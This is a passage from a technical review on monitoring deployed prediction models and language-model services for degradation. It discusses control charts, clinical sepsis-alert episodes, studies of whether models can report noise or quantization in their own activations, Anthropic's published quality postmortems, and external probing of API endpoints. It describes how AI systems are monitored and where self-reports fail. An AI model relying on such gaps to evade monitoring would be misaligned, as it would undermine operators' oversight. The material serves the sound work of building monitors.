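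Some of the detected shifts clearly harmed the model's performance. Its AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after each of the two changes in blood testing. Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but with a 14-day window they detected one in April 2020.

The daily tests used a 14-day window, so successive tests shared 13 days of data. A daily test at the 5% significance level raises false alarms on about 18 days a year, and the overlap makes those days cluster. Using the alarms to trigger retraining worked best at the 1% level, which reduces false alarms to about four days a year.

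Subasri and colleagues report that retraining raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. This figure is hard to believe, because even if the retrained model had reached 0.90, the unchanged one would have had an AUC of 0.46, which means it ranked patients worse than chance.

Control charts have had less testing on clinical AI. Feng and colleagues demonstrated CUSUM charts on simulated patients, using one each for blood pressure, heart rate and the model's prediction errors. They introduced a change at patient 30, and the alarm came at patient 35. Each chart had a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the combined rate could be as high as 15%.

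### The sepsis model that Michigan paused

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's sepsis model after nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct.

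Their weekly figures allow a rough check of whether a control chart would have been faster than the nurses. In the eight weeks before the first cases, the weekly share of patients with an alert had a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. If patient-days were independent, it would have been about 0.11. A Shewhart chart with limits set at three standard deviations, assuming independence, would have put five of those eight ordinary weeks outside the limits.

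With limits that reflect the actual variation, the chart would have raised an alarm in the second week after the first case, when the share reached 10.6%. But the share had risen because the hospitals had fewer patients, and the number of alerts had not yet increased. A chart of the total number of alerts would have stayed just inside its limit in the third week and crossed it in the fourth, about when Michigan paused the model. Even with data from all 24 hospitals, that chart would not have detected the problem sooner than the nurses did.

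### FDA policy on monitoring and updates

When Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required approved algorithms to stay unchanged, though in 2019 it had proposed letting developers describe in advance how they would make and test later changes. In December 2024, it issued final guidance on these descriptions, called predetermined change control plans. Once the FDA authorizes a plan, the developer can make the updates covered by the plan without a new submission for each.

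The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 also encourages developers to plan for monitoring a device's performance after it reaches the market. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure real-world performance, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. Neither document requires hospitals to run a monitor.

Feng and colleagues argue that an independent body should do the monitoring, because a company that monitors its own product has a conflict of interest. They also want regulators to be able to suspend an algorithm's license if its performance drifts substantially at several sites.

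### Alarm fatigue and the best threshold

People stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the chosen threshold gave six false alerts for every true one, partly because only 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of their sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to workload. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital encounters. It still found a high alert burden in the second version of Epic's model and recommends ways to silence alerts.

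These alerts are about patients, but staff may well treat alarms about a model in the same way. That would change the best threshold, because an alarm is useless if everyone ignores it. Suppose a hospital labels 100 cases a day, and a harmful shift that raises the error rate from 10% to 20% occurs every two years on average. Suppose also that staff respond to an alarm with a probability equal to the share of alarms that are true, and that the chart restarts whenever they ignore one.

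| Average run length (cases) | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are true | Cases until an alarm | Cases until staff respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 12% | 110 | 910 |
| 100,000 | 0.37 | 58% | 160 | 280 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 93% | 215 | 230 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.004 | 99% | 265 | 270 |

The chart with the fastest alarm has by far the slowest response. An average run length of about a million cases works best here, although it makes the chart much slower to detect a small rise in the error rate. This result depends on harmful shifts being rare. If they occurred every month, most alarms would be true even at an average run length of 10,000 cases, and the lowest threshold in the table would give the fastest response.

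## Whether a language model can report its own degradation

When an operator asks a language model whether something has gone wrong, the value of the reply depends on the exact question. Suppose a hospital uses a model to answer questions about patient records. If a drug guideline has changed since training, some answers will be wrong even though the records look ordinary. If a new scanner garbles the text, the inputs are unusual, but the answers may still be right. If the provider has compressed the model, the model's own processing is impaired. The operator would like the model to recognize all three problems, but the evidence differs for each, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the others.

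### Stated confidence when the data shift

To detect wrong answers, operators usually ask the model for the probability that each answer is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to assess these probabilities for 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random but states its true chance of being right. Small models can be badly calibrated. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that one with 1.5 billion parameters solved 14% of a set of mathematics problems, with an average gap of 77 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. If its confidence was always too high, it averaged about 90%. The paper also found that separate models and probes trained to predict correctness often lost their advantage on unfamiliar kinds of task.

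Constant overconfidence would not harm a monitor, which only compares this month's average confidence with that on the reference data, but confidence must fall when accuracy does. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested this with GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models, on images with increasing noise, blur or compression. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the images got worse, so a monitor based on confidence would have underestimated the drop in accuracy.

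A model may contain information about its own degradation that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared stated and internal confidence on the same degraded images and found that internal confidence signals errors that stated confidence misses. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the models' internal features that tracks accuracy well, but it is almost unrelated to the direction that determines stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two is below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction.

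Training can narrow this gap, depending on what it rewards. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers worsened the original model's calibration on unfamiliar tasks. Fine-tuning on calibrated confidence improved it, but a right answer then had higher confidence than a wrong one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Further training that rewarded accurate confidence raised this figure to over 71% with four of the five methods tested. *CALIBER* (2026) improved calibration on two question sets unlike its mathematical training data, but found that calibration under shift remains difficult.

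No such training would help in the example of the two clinics, where the model has never received the new guideline.

### Noticing unusual inputs

A model can notice that an input is odd and still get the answer wrong. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added typing errors to 5% of the words in a multiple-choice knowledge test. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the errors. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. An operator who counted remarks about typing errors would learn that the inputs had changed, but would need labels to measure the effect on accuracy. Confidence scores are no substitute for labels. In a test of models that make fixed-choice decisions, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that the scores gave no warning of the errors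 caused by typing noise.

A model also judges what is unusual by its training data and the current prompt. If a children's hospital suddenly started admitting elderly patients, the shift would be large for the hospital, but a general-purpose model would find nothing unusual in their records unless the operator had told it to expect children.

### Detecting noise in the model's own activations

The best evidence that models can detect a disturbance in their own processing comes from *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. While a model read a sentence, the researchers applied either dropout or Gaussian noise to its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Dropout sets a random share of these numbers to zero and scales up the rest, while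 Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each. Neither alteration changed the text or steered the model toward a particular word or idea.

Fornasiere and colleagues first established a useful range of alteration strengths for each model. They showed the model two sentences, altered its activations for one, and asked it which sentence the alteration affected. With a strong enough alteration, every model reached an accuracy of around 80% or more, and most reached 100%. The range runs from just below the strength at which a model's choices depart from chance to the last strength at which it still answered at least 95% of simple comprehension questions correctly.

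The test closest to monitoring used a single sentence. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a perturbation had been applied.

| Alteration | How often models answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | At most 12.6% in every model |
| Weakest in the range | At most 16.2% in every model |
| Strongest dropout | At least 66% in most models |
| Strongest noise | At least 95.9% in most models |

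For five models, the rate rose in a fairly smooth S-shaped curve as the alteration got stronger. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B did less well.

Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether the alterations simply pushed the models toward "yes" by keeping the alterations and asking unrelated questions. When the right answer was "no", as when they asked whether an English sentence was in French, no model answered "yes" more than 17.1% of the time, and six of the eight stayed at or below 6.4%. When there was no right answer, as with the result of an unseen coin toss, the rate depended on each model's general tendency to answer "yes". A general push toward "yes" therefore can't explain the main result.

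Most models gave the altered sentence a higher probability than the same sentence without the alteration. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that a model picks out the altered sentence because it finds it improbable. Fornasiere and colleagues compared these probabilities only for the task with two sentences, so the result doesn't fully rule out this explanation for the yes-or-no question.

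Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, also became better at telling dropout from noise as either disturbance got stronger. With the labels "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B identified the strongest noise correctly 86.7% of the time. None of 50 pairs of control labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern.

Olmo 3.1 32B rarely said "yes", although it was good at picking out which of two sentences had been altered. Its developers have published versions from each stage of training, so Fornasiere and colleagues could trace the cause. After the first round of fine-tuning, the model's "yes" rate rose with the strength of the alteration. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor answers that raters prefer, then lowered that rate at every strength. It also made "yes" rarer for questions with no right answer, such as the coin toss, but not for questions whose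 answer was "yes". The researchers conclude that preference training made the model more reluctant to say "yes" when unsure, without lowering its sensitivity or specifically teaching it to deny disturbances.

The conclusion about sensitivity looks right for noise but less certain for weak dropout. Olmo began to pick out the altered sentence at dropout rates just above 6% before preference training, but only above 26% afterward.

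### Anomaly detection and diagnosis

A model that reports a change in its processing may have detected that change, or only that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tried to distinguish the two by building on a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Lindsey added the representation of a concept to Claude models' activations, and the models could sometimes detect that he had done so. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept.

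When given only two possible answers, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an intervention on ordinary trials and often reported one when their activations had been altered. But they also frequently reported one when only the prompt was strange. Adding a third answer, for manipulation through the prompt, didn't help, because Llama mostly chose altered activations and Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity.

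They used meaningful concepts rather than random noise, so their result doesn't directly contradict that of Fornasiere and colleagues. However, the noise study's controls for the yes-or-no test varied the question but not the sentence, so they don't show how often a model would answer "yes" to an odd sentence when its activations were unaltered.

How much self-knowledge the task requires is also unclear. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and trained a linear classifier to identify which one. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. In the finished base model, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier did clearly better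 than chance. Such a disturbance is easy to detect, so a model that reports it may still be unable to inspect subtler parts of its processing.

Models seem to have some information about themselves that others can't easily work out. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) found that models generally predicted their own behavior, such as a particular word in their next answer, better than other models did. But the models tested were working normally, and predicting usual behavior is different from detecting that it has changed.

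General anomaly detection may be enough for an alarm that only prompts an engineer to investigate, but it raises more false alarms under benign shifts. Suppose a healthy model normally answers "yes" 12.6% of the time, but answers "yes" to 66% of a new customer's strangely formatted prompts. If those prompts make up 7% of the traffic, the overall rate rises to about 16%, as high as the rate the weakest alteration produced in any model.

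To diagnose a problem, a model must also distinguish strange prompts from impaired processing, because an engineer would respond to the first by talking to the customer and to the second by restoring an earlier version of the model. Engineers could ask the model every day whether anything seems unusual while it reads the same ordinary sentences, so that a lasting rise in "yes" answers couldn't come from the inputs. But test cases with stored answers would also reveal the change, without relying on self-knowledge. Self-reports would be most useful on live traffic, which has no stored answers, although a model is also most likely to confuse strange prompts with a fault there.

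### Injected noise and real faults

Real faults may be harder for a model to report than injected noise. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the processing of one sentence and left the processing of the question intact, so a mostly undamaged network was reporting on a brief disturbance. A bad update or heavy compression affects the processing of every word, including the question and the answer, so the model has no normal processing to use for comparison.

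Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, is a realistic test. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) asked four models in 240 ways whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights had. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 8 did not meaningfully change the replies. At 4 bits, the replies changed in some models but varied widely with the quantization method. Qwen3-32B, one of the two models that could tell dropout from noise, gave largely the same replies as before. Letting the models read their own output first did not consistently help.

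The failure at 4 bits matters more than the result for 8 bits, which is not very worrying because the text from 8-bit models is almost indistinguishable from the original's. As with confidence, the information was in the network, since a linear classifier could tell 16, 8 and 4 bits apart almost perfectly from the activations after the first quantized layer. Izawa and colleagues then trained the models to report their own bit width, which made them 100% accurate on the quantization method used in training. On other methods, the trained models reported 16 bits whenever the true figure was 8, because they had learned to recognize the traces of one method rather than quantization in general.

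*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no ability to report disturbances in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered individual parts of a model's network and asked the model whether anything had changed. The probability that a model indicated change more strongly on an altered run than on an unaltered one was 50.07%, where 50% is chance. After he trained a version of one model for the task, it classified all 200 test runs correctly, so the method could have detected the ability.

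These results are compatible with those of Fornasiere and colleagues, who used mostly larger models and disturbed every layer. The number of layers probably doesn't fully explain the difference, though, since their models could still pick out the altered sentence when only the first third of the layers was disturbed. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly in both studies.

Random damage and compression make a model's capabilities fail in a similar order. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) compressed eight models by pruning and quantization, and also damaged them at random, for example by adding noise to their weights. Within a model, the order in which 16 short-answer tasks failed under compression had a median correlation of 0.875 with the order under random damage. The match was weaker for long tasks such as writing code, where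 only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same position in the order. Under GPTQ, a quantization method, the order also differed from model to model.

This makes noise in the weights a reasonable way to simulate some effects of compression. But a model that notices noise in its activations may not notice compression, and Izawa and colleagues' results suggest that it often won't. Neither experiment simulates distribution shift, since the inputs stay the same.

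Wang and Bagci also found that damaged models show little sign of the damage. Their wrong answers were fluent and in the requested form, and the probabilities they assigned to their answers fell more slowly than their accuracy. The best of three signals that need no labels explained only 38% of the variation in lost ability when applied to a new model. Wang and Bagci conclude that detecting such damage requires labeled checks or human oversight.

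### Charting repeated self-reports

A single "yes" is weak evidence of degradation if a healthy model says "yes" about one time in eight, but an operator can ask repeatedly and feed the answers into a CUSUM chart. Suppose the chart averages 10,000 answers before a false alarm. If the "yes" rate rises from 12.6% to 66%, each answer adds an average of about 0.77 units of evidence, and the logarithmic rule gives a delay of about 12 answers. If the rate rises only to 16.2%, each answer adds about 0.0055 units, and the delay is about 1,700 answers. The more accurate calculation used earlier for error rates reduces the longer delay to about 560 answers and changes the shorter one much less.

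These rates don't describe any one model. The first is the highest that any model reached with no alteration, the last is the highest with the weakest alteration, and 66% is the lowest rate among "most models" for the strongest dropout. An operator would need to measure the rates for the deployed model. Even so, the calculation suggests that self-reports could reveal a gross disturbance within a few answers but would need hundreds to reveal a slight one.

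A model that rarely says "yes" can still be a useful source for such a chart. Suppose preference training lowers the "yes" rate from 12.6% to 1.6% without a disturbance, and from 66% to 28% with one. In the standard model of detection, with normally distributed evidence, this means that the language model's sensitivity stays the same but its threshold for saying "yes" rises by one standard deviation. A chart set to the new baseline would need about 16 answers to detect the disturbance, instead of 12. A chart still set to the old baseline would drift back toward zero even during a disturbance and alarm only by chance. The operator therefore has to measure the baseline again after every update, and can't do so if the provider updates the model without announcing it.

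Asking the model how sure it is may also help. One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, so a chart of its answers would be useless. But its stated confidence was usually lower after an alteration, and separated altered from unaltered runs 64.7% of the time. If those confidence values were normally distributed with equal spread, a chart of them would need about 65 answers to detect an alteration.

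These delays assume that the answers are independent, given the state of the model. That was roughly true in the noise study, where each trial paired a sentence with new random noise. In deployment, one fault can affect every answer in the same way. Suppose 66% of faults make the model say "yes" every time and the rest make it say "no" every time. The average "yes" rate across faults is still 66%, but with a threshold of 9.21, the chart detects the "yes" faults after six answers and never detects the "no" faults.

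Harmless changes can also affect many answers at once. If one in eight new prompt templates makes a healthy model say "yes" every time, one in eight template changes will cause a false alarm within six answers. The average run length of 10,000 answers doesn't prevent this, because the six answers are effectively one observation of the new template.

Before relying on self-reports, an operator could create several faulty versions of the model, for example with different kinds of compression, and measure how often each one says "yes" when asked whether it is degraded. Collecting 100 answers from each of ten faulty versions would reveal much more than collecting 1,000 from one, because answers from a single version can't show how many kinds of fault the model fails to report.

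## Detecting degraded language model services from outside

A language model's performance can fall while its weights stay the same. A commercial service also depends on software that sends each request to a server, assembles the instructions and earlier conversation that the model reads, does the arithmetic, and picks each token from the model's probabilities. A fault or a deliberate change in any of these steps can make the answers worse.

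A model is poorly placed to detect faults in its own service because it has access only to its current input. If the software deletes half of a conversation, the model receives a shorter conversation with no sign of the gap. An instruction to keep answers brief looks like any other instruction. Some numerical faults occur when the software picks the next token, after the network has finished its computation, so they leave no trace in the model's activations at that point. The model can detect an odd word only afterward, when it processes its own text. Self-reports are therefore unlikely to reveal such faults, and someone has to measure the service from outside the model.

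Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published accounts of two such episodes. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes to the company's products, mainly the programming tool Claude Code.

| What went wrong | Affected | Start | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
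| Output contained stray characters | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| The likeliest token sometimes vanished | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, probably some of Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku), September 12 (Opus) | About 10 and 18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | Claude Code | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
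| Limit on the length of answers | Claude Code | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change made it far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few users got repeated bad answers while most got none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon Bedrock, which also offers the model, the bug never affected more than 0.18% of requests.

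The second bug gave high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The third came from a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes dropped the top one. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this bug. Engineers removed the workaround on August 26 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

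Users were the first to notice the drop in Claude's quality. By late August, developers were widely sharing examples of poor answers, according to The Decoder's news report *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs. On August 30, Willison (2025), a software developer, drew attention to a notice in which Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, up to August 28. The dates match the second bug, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 for another five days. Willison found the notice remarkable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, which is also why a provider can't simply treat complaints as an alarm.

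In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says its evaluations missed the drop partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes." A test that scores only the final result misses mistakes that the model corrects along the way. Anthropic also says that its regular evaluations did not run continuously on the systems that served users, and that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

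The third bug was especially hard to reproduce because it could disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools. A direct test of the faulty step might still have found it sooner. The test would give the approximate method and an exact one the same probabilities, and a single missing top token would prove the fault. A programmer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one component at a time. But such a test would have needed to reproduce production conditions, because the method failed only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method.

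### Three product changes in 2026

After the first episode, Anthropic planned to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. The second episode arose in the software between the user and the API, the interface through which programs call the model, so an evaluation that called the API directly would not have detected the problem.

Anthropic's tests had detected the effect of the first change, showing that medium reasoning effort made Claude slightly less capable but much faster. Anthropic judged this a good trade. Users disagreed, but most kept the new default even after the company made the setting easier to see. The company and its customers had different tolerances, in the sense used earlier.

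The second change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the deletion to repeat on every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later gave the faulty code and the related repositories to its review tool, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

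The third change added a prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. While looking into the complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop. With many lines and many evaluations, one such drop could be due to chance, but that is less likely because it appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

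Users again noticed the problem first. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks," and that some users felt Anthropic had dismissed their complaints.

One outside analysis measured how Claude worked instead of scoring its answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. She found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, after less research. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her report, but the symptoms fit the three causes. Any customer who keeps logs can chart the number of files read before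 each edit without needing labels.

### How many tasks a small drop takes

If the success rate on a set of test tasks falls from 70% to 67%, each task supplies only about 0.0021 units of evidence. For a CUSUM chart with an average run length of 10,000 tasks, the logarithmic rule gives a delay of roughly 4,400 tasks. The closer calculation used earlier gives about 1,100 for a chart tuned to exactly this drop. At 50 tasks a day, detection would take between three weeks and three months, whereas the limit on answer length was in place for four days.

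A single comparison before release has the same difficulty. If engineers test the old and new versions on 500 separate tasks each, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so a three-point drop is hard to distinguish from noise. They need about 3,000 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level. If they give both versions the same tasks, and 8% of tasks go from success to failure while 5% go the other way, about 900 tasks are enough.

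Averages also dilute a fault that affects only some requests. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally succeeded on 70% of tasks but on only 50% of those sent to the wrong servers. Its overall success rate would still have been 66.8% in the worst hour and 69.84% during the first three weeks. For the smaller drop, the logarithmic rule gives a detection delay of about 1.5 million tasks, and a chart with an average run length of 10,000 would raise many false alarms before then.

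A separate chart for the misconfigured servers would show the full fall from 70% to 50%, and by the same rule, about 110 tasks would be enough to detect it. Only the provider can draw that chart, because customers don't know which server answered them.

### Probing a service with fixed prompts

A customer who can't afford to run thousands of test tasks can send the same short prompt repeatedly and check whether the distribution of answers has changed. Each probe can be very cheap because nobody has to judge whether the answer is right.

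Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens, which carry far more information than the token alone. These numbers vary slightly even if nothing has changed, because the service processes requests in batches and on different machines. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over two periods and computes the mean difference across the $k$ tokens:

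$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{new}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{old}}\right|$$

Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 versions of five small open models, altered by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise. The method separated altered from original models with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a benchmark of 100 algebra questions. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly probes cost $0.14 a year, while the algebra questions cost $332.

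They then probed 189 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) from ten providers every hour for over four months. The detector compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the 24 before it. It flagged a change when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. Despite these strict conditions, the detector flagged 37 changes at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. It flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

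Nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier ones. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The thresholds are rules of thumb, with no guaranteed average run length. Because the detector compares neighboring days, it could miss a service that drifts slowly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes in a model using only its output tokens. It doesn't need log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. The method looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model should always pick its most likely token, and most prompts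 do give the same answer every time, but on a tied prompt the answer varies between the two tokens. Even a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

The method finds prompts where two tokens are tied for most likely by trying random prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. It samples each tied prompt 50 times as a reference and later checks five prompts with three samples each. If two tokens are still tied, the three samples for a prompt agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the best earlier one that uses only output tokens, though using log probabilities is even cheaper where a provider offers them. Chauvin and colleagues found tied prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints.

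In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The trial counted only changes that lasted at least four days. This filters out brief fluctuations, but it also means the method would not have reported the limit on answer length before Anthropic removed it.

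*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares whole sets of short answers. Each fingerprint takes 800 requests, and the monitor accumulates evidence from successive fingerprints as e-values. In controlled tests, it detected a new model version, new inference software and compression to 8 bits at the next fingerprint. In Izawa and colleagues' experiments, models' own replies had barely reflected 8-bit compression. The monitor needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which makes answers slightly less varied.

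All three methods detect changes, which may or may not be harmful. The Mistral model's larger replacement could well have been better for many customers. In one case from the log-probability study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text. Leshin and colleagues' monitor also flagged an endpoint whose provider confirmed moving it to different hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, almost every fingerprint triggered an alarm, so a customer there would learn only that the service keeps changing slightly.

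The probes would also have missed much of what went wrong at Anthropic. If 16% of requests go to a faulty server, the average log probability moves by only 16% of the fault's effect, so the fault would have to change typical probabilities about 500-fold to push $S$ above 1.0. A probe sent to the API couldn't have detected any of the three changes in 2026. A probe sent through Claude Code would probably have revealed the new instruction, but a single message couldn't have triggered the deletion bug, which required a session idle for an hour.

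Cheap probes still help customers decide when to run expensive evaluations. Customers can't rerun the old service once it has changed, so they should store the results of several hundred test tasks in advance. After an alarm, they can rerun the tasks and compare each new result with the stored one.

### Sequential tests on an agent's steps

A customer can also look for failure within a single job. An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, and a second model, called a verifier, can score each action. Stopping the agent whenever a score looks low will end many jobs that would have succeeded, because a long job has many scores and any of them could be low.

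Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn the scores into a sequential test. The null hypothesis is that the job will succeed. After step $t$, the test compares how probable the scores so far are among failed jobs and among successful ones:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{succeed}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}$$

This is the likelihood ratio used in control charts, applied to the whole sequence of scores, so the scores needn't be independent. The method has three stages:

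1. Collect a few hundred finished jobs and label each one a success or a failure.
2. On one part of them, train a simple classifier for each step that estimates the chance of success from the scores so far. If 70% of jobs succeed overall and the classifier gives this one 40%, $M_t$ is $(0.6/0.4) \times (0.7/0.3)$, or 3.5.
3. On the successful jobs in the other part, record the highest value that $M_t$ reaches in each. Set the alarm threshold so that, with high confidence, only the permitted share of successful jobs would ever exceed it.

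The third stage protects against classifier errors. With a 10% limit on false alarms and the error allowance that Sadhuka and colleagues use, it needs at least 49 successful jobs, because the test never raises an alarm with fewer.

Sadhuka and colleagues tried the method on six sets of mathematical and factual questions with three agents. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, they allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful jobs. The method stopped 78% of failing jobs and 31% of successful ones. Stopping whenever the raw score fell below 0.4 stopped 84% of failing jobs but also 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, with the false-alarm limit set at 30%, the method stopped failing jobs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods.

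In one setting on the mathematics problems, early stopping cut the number of tokens by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Few operators would accept that loss unless tokens were very expensive or they could hand stopped jobs to a person or a better model.

E-valuator assesses individual jobs, but an operator could chart the share it stops to monitor the health of the service. With the HotpotQA rates and a success rate of 70%, it would stop 45.1% of jobs. If success fell to 67%, it would stop 46.5%. By the logarithmic rule, a CUSUM chart would need about 23,000 jobs to detect that rise, about five times as many as if the outcomes were known. A busy service might handle that many in a day, and the chart would need no new labels. However, harder tasks could also raise the share, so a rise wouldn't show that the model had got worse.

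The chart would also fail if the change in the service altered the verifier's scores. Logs in timetobuildbob's *I Was Running Broken AI for 5 Days* indicate that this may have happened to one Claude Code user during the limit on answer length. A score based mainly on completed work fell from 0.712 to 0.655, while the average grade a language model gave the transcripts rose from 0.604 to 0.716. The grading model may have given shorter text higher grades, although the user may also have changed the grading model at about that time. Neither score had an alarm set on it.

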